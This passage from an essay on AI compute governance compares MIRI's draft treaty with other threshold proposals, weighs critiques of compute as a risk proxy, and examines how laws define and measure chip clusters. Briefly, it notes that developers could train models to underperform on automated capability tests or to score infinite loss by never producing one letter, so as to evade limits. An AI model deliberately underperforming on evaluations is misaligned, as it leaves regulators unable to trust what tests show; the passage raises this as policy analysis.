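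A member of MIRI's team replied that the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold 500 times lower than the commenter's. They also recommended assuming 8-bit training, which doubles each chip's speed. Corrected this way, the commenter's method gives a limit of 32 chips.

The reply is right that the disagreement is over where the training ban should start. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 64 would take six months, so anyone who accepts a ban at 10^24 has a decent reason to prefer a 16-chip threshold. But the same two-year margin would allow a threshold of 160 chips if the ban started at 10^25 FLOP, and 1,600 if it started at 10^26. The case for monitoring university labs is only as strong as the case for banning models the size of Qwen3-8B, and MIRI accepts that models well above that size aren't yet dangerous in the sense it cares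 about.

If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would become ten times better in just over two years, not 50 years. The commenter's higher limit of 64 would therefore depend on the ban on research almost as much as a limit of 16 does.

Another commenter thought superintelligence might be possible with as little as 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in just over a day. If so, no limit on clusters would be low enough, and the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on enforcing such a limit.

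### Labs, hospitals and small firms

Scher and colleagues defend the limit partly on the grounds that very few individuals own 16 H100s. That is true, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. But MIRI notes that 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, which puts the limit almost exactly at the scale where academic AI research happens.

The limit will also allow fewer chips as they improve, because it is based on computing power (and, in the current draft, memory) rather than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's comparison, seven of Google's TPUv7 chips would already exceed it.

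The draft gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, 24 chips in total, as an example of a cluster it covers. A hospital that used such a cluster to read scans would probably have to move the servers to a monitored facility and connect to them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. A hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient records in the building might disagree. If the hospital later wanted to sell a server, its government would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the transfer.

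The hospital could keep running its existing models. If it wanted to train a new one above 10^22 FLOP, treaty staff could look at the training data, under rules meant to protect health records, unless the technical body had made an exception for that kind of medical work. The easiest way for the hospital to avoid inspection might be to get rid of one server, since sixteen H100s are within the limit. Many small owners would presumably buy two servers instead of three for the same reason.

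A start-up or university department that studies training methods would have a harder time. The list of approved techniques would keep it from trying a new method in any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the research ban might forbid the project at any size. Moving the chips would be a minor nuisance by comparison. In the conference version, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and mean giving up some useful AI. They accept this because they think racing towards superintelligence is worse.

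Scher and colleagues have no full count of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so they roughly estimate how quickly governments might register them by fitting a curve to a dataset that Pilz and colleagues assembled. That dataset leaves out small systems, so the curve is an extrapolation for the clusters that small owners hold. The Commerce Department expected its much higher thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would presumably cover thousands of owners, most of whom have never dealt with an AI regulator.

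### Earlier and milder designs

MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP has the same ceiling as an earlier draft treaty, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Under the draft, states would regulate runs above a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's approval threshold, and report large concentrations of advanced chips to international authorities. The draft doesn't define "large", so a small lab might have to justify its training runs without having to register its chips.

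In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposes that only an international laboratory called MAGIC could exceed 10^24 FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. He argues that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. Below that limit but above a lower threshold, which 16 H100s can reach in under two days, a developer would have to give regulators positive evidence that its system was safe. Miotti admits that experts don't know how to produce such evidence, so this requirement, taken literally, would ban development in the middle tier too.

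*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes another plan with a joint laboratory, this time for models above 10^23 FLOP. The plan would ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP until adequate safety measures exist.

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, suggested two thresholds without giving numbers. Inspectors would oversee any run above the "Frontier" threshold. Runs above the "Horizon" threshold would be forbidden unless every participating state and a large majority of an expert board approved them. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day to avoid a sudden leap when a pause ends, and the board could lower them quickly after a breakthrough in algorithms.

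Dalrymple would count all the computation behind a model since September 2021, including the training of any model it builds on or takes data from. This closes a loophole, but it could be very hard on small users. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a student who fine-tuned it for an afternoon on eight chips would start with that total already counted toward the new model. MIRI's separate limit on further training avoids this problem because it counts only the new computation.

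*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button" and reviews ways to stop large runs. It doesn't set an exact ceiling, but mentions 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) for clusters as figures that regulatory proposals often use. An expert panel would revise the ceiling, lowering it when a model matched earlier results with less compute. Scher and colleagues group this plan with Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* as attempts to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready.

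Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes much milder rules. They start with a duty to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, which could later become a duty to submit risk assessments and eventually to get approval, as for rocket launches. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that the rules affect only the five to ten biggest companies.

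| Proposal | Runs that need approval or oversight | Runs banned | Clusters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24; above 10^23 for further training of existing models | Above 16 H100-equivalents |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 | Large concentrations, no figure |
| Dalrymple's two thresholds | Above "Frontier", no figure | Above "Horizon" by default, no figure | None |
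| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Cites 10^25 FLOP as a possible trigger | Above a ceiling still to be chosen | Cites 10^20 FLOP/s |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Above 10^26 FLOP, in time | None outright | Large data centres, no figure |

Belfield and MIRI disagree mainly about whether dangerous models will keep needing more compute than almost anyone can afford. Belfield assumes they will, but concedes that the plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved a lot or if developers learned to train across scattered sites. MIRI expects both changes unless governments stop them. Registering 16-chip clusters would waste inspectors' time if Belfield's assumption holds, but if MIRI is right, a threshold that only rises would eventually miss the dangerous training runs.

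### Who would decide

None of these plans gives the public a vote or a hearing. MIRI's treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change the thresholds or the cluster limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. A French university would therefore need permission from an American and a Chinese official to train a modest model, though France had no vote on the rules.

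Scher and colleagues justify this by the two countries' lead in AI and the need to act quickly, and no treaty would work without both countries. The approach fits less well with what other specialists want. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which combined an expert survey with a public consultation, found general agreement that several groups of stakeholders should set thresholds, but participants were divided on what role training compute should play.

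Critics also worry that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. In the conference version, Scher and colleagues agree that it could, but consider the alternative worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a strong reply to people who want no rules at all, but a weaker one to people who want to regulate only the largest sites, since that would also restrain the leading companies and wouldn't require a file on every university lab.

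Miotti presents MAGIC as a form of democratic oversight and cites a British poll in which 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. But governments would do the overseeing, and the public would have no way to object to a particular training run or to ask why officials had refused one.

The public would also learn little from MIRI's treaty body, which could publish detailed test results only if the director-general thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Scher and colleagues cite a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Their suggested conditions for ending the halt include a version of the scientific consensus requirement but not public buy-in, so Washington and Beijing could end it together without asking anyone else.

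## The case against using compute as the trigger

MIRI's draft treaty uses compute as a stand-in for danger, as do the European and American laws, though much less drastically. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that this is a mistake. Hooker's reasons are that compute predicts risk poorly, that lawmakers never justified the thresholds they chose, and that any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Most of this critique has held up well since 2024, but it counts against some uses of compute far more than others.

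### Hooker's objections

A FLOP total measures how much arithmetic went into a model, not what the model can do. If two developers train similar models with the same compute and only one adds safety training, a compute threshold treats both as equally risky. Small models have also improved quickly. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

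That comparison is a bit weaker than it looks, because a model's size doesn't determine its training compute. Developers now train small models on far more data, which takes more compute. BLOOM's training run used about 366 billion tokens, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters but took more than four times as much compute to train. A FLOP count would therefore pick up some of the progress in small models.

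Hooker argues more convincingly that nobody knows where to put the threshold. "Scaling laws" are formulas that predict how much better a model will get at guessing the next word as its compute grows. They are much less reliable for the abilities that worry governments. Skill at writing code has improved fairly steadily with compute, but other skills appear suddenly or improve erratically, and many published formulas rest on fewer than 100 models. So no one could have shown that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, and Hooker points out that no government tried. When Biden's order set that number, no model on the market had reached it. Three states have since copied it, but the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) still finds no strong technical basis for it.

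Hooker's best example is the lower American threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

### What has changed since 2024

The compute needed to train a model of a given capability may be falling about threefold each year, as MIRI's treaty assumes. The price of using such a model seems to have fallen at least as fast.

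Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another, and a wider analysis that found a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower these prices, so the falls don't measure how quickly training is getting more efficient.

Developers have also found large gains after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Reasoning models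 also use more compute on each answer, which training totals don't include. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, roughly when developers turned to these methods.

Reinforcement learning uses compute, so a law can count it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. A year later, in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all computation that directly helps update a model's parameters. They accepted that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and said they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Counting reinforcement learning fixes the threshold for o3, but it doesn't address the extra compute used when the model runs.

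Models derived from other models are harder to cover with a compute threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one and gets much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but according to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so a developer who starts from someone else's open model can stay far below the threshold.

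### What this means for mid-sized clusters

A thousand H100s need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. If training gets three times more efficient each year, then in three years the same chips could train a model that matches today's 10^26 FLOP model in about three and a half months. The owner would need no new hardware, and the run would be well below every general threshold now in force.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that run on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less, so nobody needs a cluster just to use last year's best abilities. But the owner of a thousand H100s could run at least a thousand copies of such a model, or modify it. One per cent of the compute used to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which a thousand H100s can perform in a day and a half and 16 can perform in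 three months. These capabilities give governments a decent reason to take an interest in mid-sized clusters.

That fine-tuning run is a poor reason to lower the training threshold, because a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover EngGPT2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a model small enough for a phone. Hooker also warns that a model needs more compute for each language it learns, so a single threshold penalises developers who try to serve small languages. A low threshold would affect developers like the Swiss team behind Apertus, which covers more than a thousand languages.

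The harm from over-inclusion depends on what crossing the threshold requires. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax", which is fair if the developer has to commission audits and write a risk framework. The burden is much smaller for a university that has to file a yearly form listing its chips. Hooker's objections concern training runs and are much weaker against a cluster registry, because an entry of 1,000 H100s is true whatever the owner does with them.

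### Testing what models can do

If capability is what matters, the alternative is to measure it, as Senator Warner's S.5061 would. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a capability-based definition that the agency would update regularly. Either approach would cover a dangerous model trained on a small cluster and exempt Llama-3.2-1B.

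Good tests are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, so that researchers can measure how much difference the model makes. A large company can afford this for a few models a year, but a university department that fine-tunes 50 models a year can't afford to test them all, and most of the tests would be a waste of time.

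Somebody therefore has to decide which models to test before knowing what they can do, which brings back the original problem. Cheap automated tests could help with that choice, but a developer who wanted to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on them. Capability tests also come too late for a cluster registry, because a new cluster has no trained models to test. A government would still need some measure of hardware to decide which clusters to register.

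### Regulating the biggest developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the company instead of the model, with a trigger such as the company's yearly spending on AI research. This makes sense for risks that no single model creates. A company with bad security puts all of its models at risk, and a company that uses unreleased models for its own research may never have a product for a regulator to examine.

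Ball had criticised compute thresholds for some time in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball calls Biden's threshold a plausible first draft for getting the few leading companies to talk to the government, but thinks thresholds probably won't work for rules that impose real costs. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. They do, but this incentive probably matters only for runs close to a threshold. On MIRI's figure of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a 10^25 FLOP run costs around $10 million, so developers already have plenty of reason to spend less.

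California, New York and Illinois already combine the two approaches, with a compute threshold for models and heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up could raise billions and train a very powerful model before it sold anything, and a military laboratory may have no revenue. Spending is a better measure, though companies have some freedom to decide what counts as research and which subsidiary pays for it.

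A spending trigger would exempt nearly every mid-sized cluster. At $40,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s cost $400 million, well below the $1 billion a year needed to trigger the cap in California's SB 27. People who worry mainly about OpenAI and Anthropic will see that as an advantage, but it doesn't help anyone worried about a small biology company with a thousand chips.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

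OpenAI's leaders have suggested a metric that would reflect better algorithms as well as more chips. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI gets and to put safeguards in place before each increase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the metric the week before in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

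A model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well it predicts text it has never seen. At each point the model assigns a probability, *p*, to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, so a lower figure means better predictions. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI calculates loss in the usual way, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the mathematics model 47%.

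Loss has one clear advantage over FLOP, which is that a developer who finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute is still covered, because the loss is the same. Loss also shows that progress in pre-training has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pre-training loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026.

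Loss does not capture anything that happens after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A regulator who relied on loss would have seen almost no progress in the years when reasoning models arrived. Companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, so a regulator would need a shared test instead.

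Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he sees serious problems with using it as a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable and developers could game it. As Lorica explains, a cap on pre-training would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and they could use the wait to look for better training methods.

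In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show that a developer could crudely cheat on a perplexity limit just by training a model never to output the letter Z. The first time a Z came up in the test, the model would give it zero probability and the loss would be infinite, so the model would look incapable while being nearly as useful as before. An auditor would spot this at once but might miss something subtler. They also worry that companies would stockpile better algorithms they weren't allowed to use, which could then leak. Such a leak would help the owners of smaller clusters more than almost any chip purchase could.

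They still support the limit, as part of a larger set of rules with an independent referee, because even an imperfect limit would gain time. That seems reasonable for a handful of companies that have agreed to slow down, but the limit would be of little use to a registry. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but it can't see the loss of the customer's model, and most models from mid-sized clusters would be far from a limit meant for frontier models.

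### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and agree that risk estimates and capability tests would be more accurate. They prefer compute because a regulator can use it early, since a developer can estimate a run's total before training starts. The calculation takes little effort, and a cloud company can check it without learning any trade secrets. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so a threshold mostly leaves small developers alone.

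Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, and use test results to decide what the developer must do next. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes thresholds as an imprecise way to select models for evaluation. Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about this and misrepresents the existing rules. They have a point, since both Biden's order and the EU's AI Act mainly used the threshold to make developers report and test their models. The AI Act also lets the Commission change the threshold as technology improves.

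This answers the complaint about harmless models quite well, because an unnecessary notification is a small burden. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the tests. Heim and Koessler leave some of those to other laws. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones with the most compute, so new dangers should appear there first. That is probably still true, and it gives regulators some warning, but not much if the same ability can run on a home computer a year later.

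Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds doesn't cover MIRI's proposed treaty, which would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, regardless of what the model could do. They allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, but only if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary.

### The top 10 to 20 models

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such thresholds will cover, and the Center for Data Innovation cites a separate projection by Epoch AI.

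| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning (median) | End of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| Kumar and Manning (median) | End of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| Epoch AI | By 2027 | – | About 30 |
| Epoch AI | By 2030 | – | Over 200 |

The two forecasts for around the end of 2026 are close to each other, but there doesn't seem to be a published count for this year to check them against. Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Since then, most leading companies have said little about their compute use, so outsiders would have to estimate many of the totals. A mandatory register of training runs would provide the count, and legislators could then see how many developers a threshold covered before they changed it.

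The critics and defenders of compute are closer on how to select models than their papers suggest, since both sides have proposed doing it by rank. Erben and colleagues suggest using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of those above a fixed level of capability. If Kumar and Manning are right, the European threshold already covers about four to eight times that many. Hooker would also give extra scrutiny each year to the top 5 to 10% of models, but ranked on an index of several measures, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income instead of by a fixed sum.

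One simple version would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this to add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but developers would find it harder to plan because whether a model was covered would depend partly on their competitors' secret training runs.

A relative threshold, unlike a fixed one, also rises as the largest training runs grow. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25 today, which 10,000 H100s reach in just under five months. Heim and Koessler say training compute grows about fourfold a year, so in two years the threshold would be 8 × 10^26 and the same cluster would need more than six years to reach it. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the cluster would then need only about 16 days to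 train a model as capable as one trained at today's threshold, and its owner wouldn't have to report the run.

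## How to define a cluster in law

A cluster register could still list that owner, because registration wouldn't depend on what anyone trains. But lawmakers would first have to define a cluster, and owners who didn't want to register would look for gaps in the definition. American officials have tried to write one twice, in President Biden's 2023 order and in the Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024. Neither specified how to count a cluster's operations, so owners couldn't be sure whether the limit was 50,000 H100s or 100,000.

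### The 2023 order and its revision

The order covered a cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre, were linked by a network of over 100 Gbit/s (billion bits per second), and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). Biden also used this definition in a planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies. By default, the companies would have reported a customer's training run only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on such a cluster.

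Under the location condition, machines in separate data centres did not count as one cluster, however fast the link between them. The order didn't define "datacenter", so a campus of four halls could have counted as one data centre or four. If each hall held 30,000 H100s, the owner would have had to report a cluster of 120,000 under the first reading and nothing under the second.

The network condition excluded chips that share a room but can't work together quickly, such as servers still in their boxes. This makes sense because, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), fast links are essential for training frontier models with current techniques. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines count together if a chain of links joins them through others. But the order didn't specify whether 100 Gbit/s referred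 to each cable or to each server's total. A server with four 50 Gbit/s cables would meet the threshold only if it applied to the total.

The capacity condition excluded smaller clusters, but it counted a cluster's full capacity even if its chips were underused. This was sensible, since an owner could otherwise have avoided reporting by leaving chips idle until the report was due.

The Commerce Department's proposal in the Federal Register broadened the definition of a cluster by dropping the requirement for a single data centre. Chips in different buildings or cities could then form one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. The proposal also narrowed the definition by raising the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded older clusters with 200 Gbit/s equipment.

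### How many H100s make 10^20?

The Department's proposal also added two rules for counting operations. The first counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the basic step in training a neural network, as two operations, as the industry does. The second excluded any speed gained from "sparsity", a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's highest advertised speeds assume that half the numbers in one input are zeros in a regular pattern, which is rarely true in training.

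The proposal didn't specify a precision, though developers can train with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

| Counting rule | Rated speed of an H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add as one operation | 495 | 202,000 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 51,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,000 |

The order's wording allowed all four rows of the table. The proposal ruled out the first and last, but the remaining two differ by a factor of two. CoreWeave's cluster at Marble, equivalent to 79,000 H100s, would have been under the limit if counted at 16 bits and well over it at 8. The 8-bit count is probably the better reading because the proposal referred to a theoretical maximum, though CoreWeave might have disputed it.

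Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). Using this measure in the American limit would have removed the need to argue about precision.

Training runs are counted differently, however. A run's total is the larger of its 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations in the format the developer used. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers can reach the treaty's training limit twice as fast on a cluster whose official capacity is unchanged. An inspector who divided the training limit by that capacity would overestimate the time an 8-bit run needs by a factor of two.

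For more than a decade, the American formula for rating computers under export controls included low-precision operations, which cheap processors had become good at because video and sound processing use them. This overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The 2006 formula counted only 64-bit operations.

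The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules still define a "supercomputer" by its performance at high precision. The machine must be capable of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP/s) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, enough for about 400 racks. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them would qualify. High precision suits a rule about weapons simulations and other scientific work, but it is a poor choice for an AI register because AI training depends on the low-precision operations that the Bureau stopped counting in 2006.

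### Chips, H100-equivalents, price and power

Whether an owner has to register a cluster can depend on how the law measures its size. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a small cluster in Shanghai with ten servers, each holding eight chips, from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and another Chinese maker. They rate these 80 chips as equal to about 60 H100s. The site's power supply is designed for 180 kilowatts, but the computing equipment draws only about 54.5. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the design capacity is equivalent to 129 H100s and the measured draw to 39. With a threshold of 100 H100s, the owner would have to register only if the law used the design capacity, not the measured draw, the chip count or the H100 rating.

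Counting chips is the easiest method, since an inspector can do it by hand. But a limit of 1,000 chips would treat a thousand A100s, equivalent to about 315 H100s, the same as a thousand Blackwells, equivalent to about 2,300 at 16 bits. The Bureau considered counting processors before it changed its formula in 2006, but decided that this and the other alternatives either raised problems of definition or required too much confidential data from manufacturers.

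H100-equivalents account for differences in speed between chips, and the market is starting to use a similar unit. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced futures contracts on compute. The unit is one H100 running for an hour at 16 bits, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. However, there is no universal conversion table. China's official statistics count at 32 bits, and a common Chinese billing unit is based on 312 trillion operations per second, the speed of an A100. Li and colleagues' ratings, which are based partly on measured performance, differ from ratings calculated from manufacturers' datasheets by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31%, in the other direction, for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

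They conclude that datasheets are inadequate and propose measuring what a cluster delivers after allowing for heat, faults and competing jobs. They work for a company that is developing a system to measure this, but they have a good point about billing, because a customer shouldn't pay for speed that never arrives. If a register used delivered compute, however, a cluster with a broken cooling system could drop below the threshold until somebody fixed it. An official table of datasheet speeds, with a new row for each new chip, would be less precise but much easier to check.

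Invoices are better used as evidence of who has bought chips than as the legal test for a cluster. Every purchase leaves an invoice, which makes a price threshold attractive, but prices vary a lot for the same hardware. A thousand H100s cost $40 million at $40,000 each, or about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a retail price for them, and a university may receive chips as a gift. A fixed sum also buys more computing power as chips improve, so a price threshold would gradually exempt more powerful clusters.

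Several American proposals use power as the measure, partly because it is hard to hide and utilities already measure it. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, Senator Warner's threshold of 25 megawatts is about 18,000 H100s, and the House bill's 50 megawatts is about 36,000. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a July 2025 order meant to speed up construction, covers projects with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, or about 71,000 H100s.

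Most of the mid-sized range is below all of these limits. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 14 megawatts, so its owner would not have to disclose anything under either bill, even though the cluster could train a model past the European threshold in a month. To cover 1,000 H100s, Congress would have to lower the limit to 1.4 megawatts, and many data centres with no AI chips would then have to file too.

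A fixed power threshold also corresponds to more computing capacity over time because newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent, as *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) notes. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips has the capacity of about 164 H100s at 16 bits and draws roughly 130 kilowatts. That is about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, so a 25-megawatt site can now hold considerably more capacity than Warner's threshold suggests.

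### Who should register?

The definitions also disagree about which chips belong to the same cluster.

| Definition | Location | Network | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | One data centre | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second, precision unstated |
| 2024 proposal | Anywhere | Over 300 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 without sparsity, precision unstated |
| Scher and colleagues | Same place is enough | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or working together, is also enough | More than 16 H100-equivalents, in speed or memory |
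| Epoch AI | One continuous campus | No requirement | 1,000 H100-equivalents since 2024 |
| Export rules on supercomputers | Within 41,600 cubic feet | No set speed | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 |

Suppose six companies each keep 20,000 H100s in the same building. If the landlord's network connected them at over 100 Gbit/s, Biden's 2023 order could have treated them as a single cluster of 120,000, even though no tenant could use another's chips. The order required whoever acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report it. In this case it would have been unclear who had to report, because no tenant possessed the whole cluster and the landlord might not have owned any of the chips.

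Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the same thing can happen with three tenants who each own one eight-chip server, because being in the same place is enough. This is defensible in a treaty against secret training, since somebody could connect the servers in an afternoon. For an ordinary register, each tenant should register its own chips. The landlord should give officials a list of tenants and each one's contracted power, which would help officials notice a tenant that hadn't registered.

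Rented chips raise a similar question about possession. According to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Locke Lord, the 2024 proposal covered cloud companies as well as developers. But the proposal didn't define "possession", so it is unclear whether a customer who rented 110,000 H100s for a week would have had to report too.

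The cloud company should register the whole cluster at full capacity, so that the entry stays the same however many chips it rents out each day. Large customers need a separate test based on chip-hours. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for three days and one who rents 1,000 for a month both use 720,000 chip-hours, enough for about 10^24 FLOP. A threshold based on the number of chips rented at once could miss the second customer, and a monthly average would understate how many chips the first used at once.

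A cloud company can add up the chip-hours it sells to each customer. Its records don't cover other companies' machines or the customer's own, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. A customer who rents from three companies should therefore have to report the total.

Many owners of AI chips use them for purposes other than AI. The phrase "for training AI" in the American definition could refer to what a cluster can do or to what its owner does with it. If it refers to use, a laboratory that simulates the climate on 110,000 H100s would not have to report them until it started training an AI model. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft covers any hardware above the limit that an owner could configure for AI.

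That would include some animation studios. By Nvidia's ratings, roughly a hundred of its RTX 4090 gaming cards have the same 16-bit speed as 16 H100s. The owner of a science or graphics cluster should register it according to what the hardware can do and state its main use. Officials could then excuse the owner from further duties until that use changed. Filling in a short form would burden a studio far less than moving its computers to a monitored building, which the draft treaty might require.

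Upgrades can take a cluster past a threshold without any new construction. If an owner replaced 60,000 H100s with the same number of Blackwells, capacity would rise to about 136,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Under the 2024 proposal, a lawyer could have argued that buying replacement parts didn't count as acquiring or developing a cluster. A better rule would require the owner to update the entry before switching on any upgrade that takes the cluster past a threshold or more than 20% above its last registered capacity. The 20% should be measured from the last entry, because otherwise five upgrades of 19% would more than double the cluster without an update.

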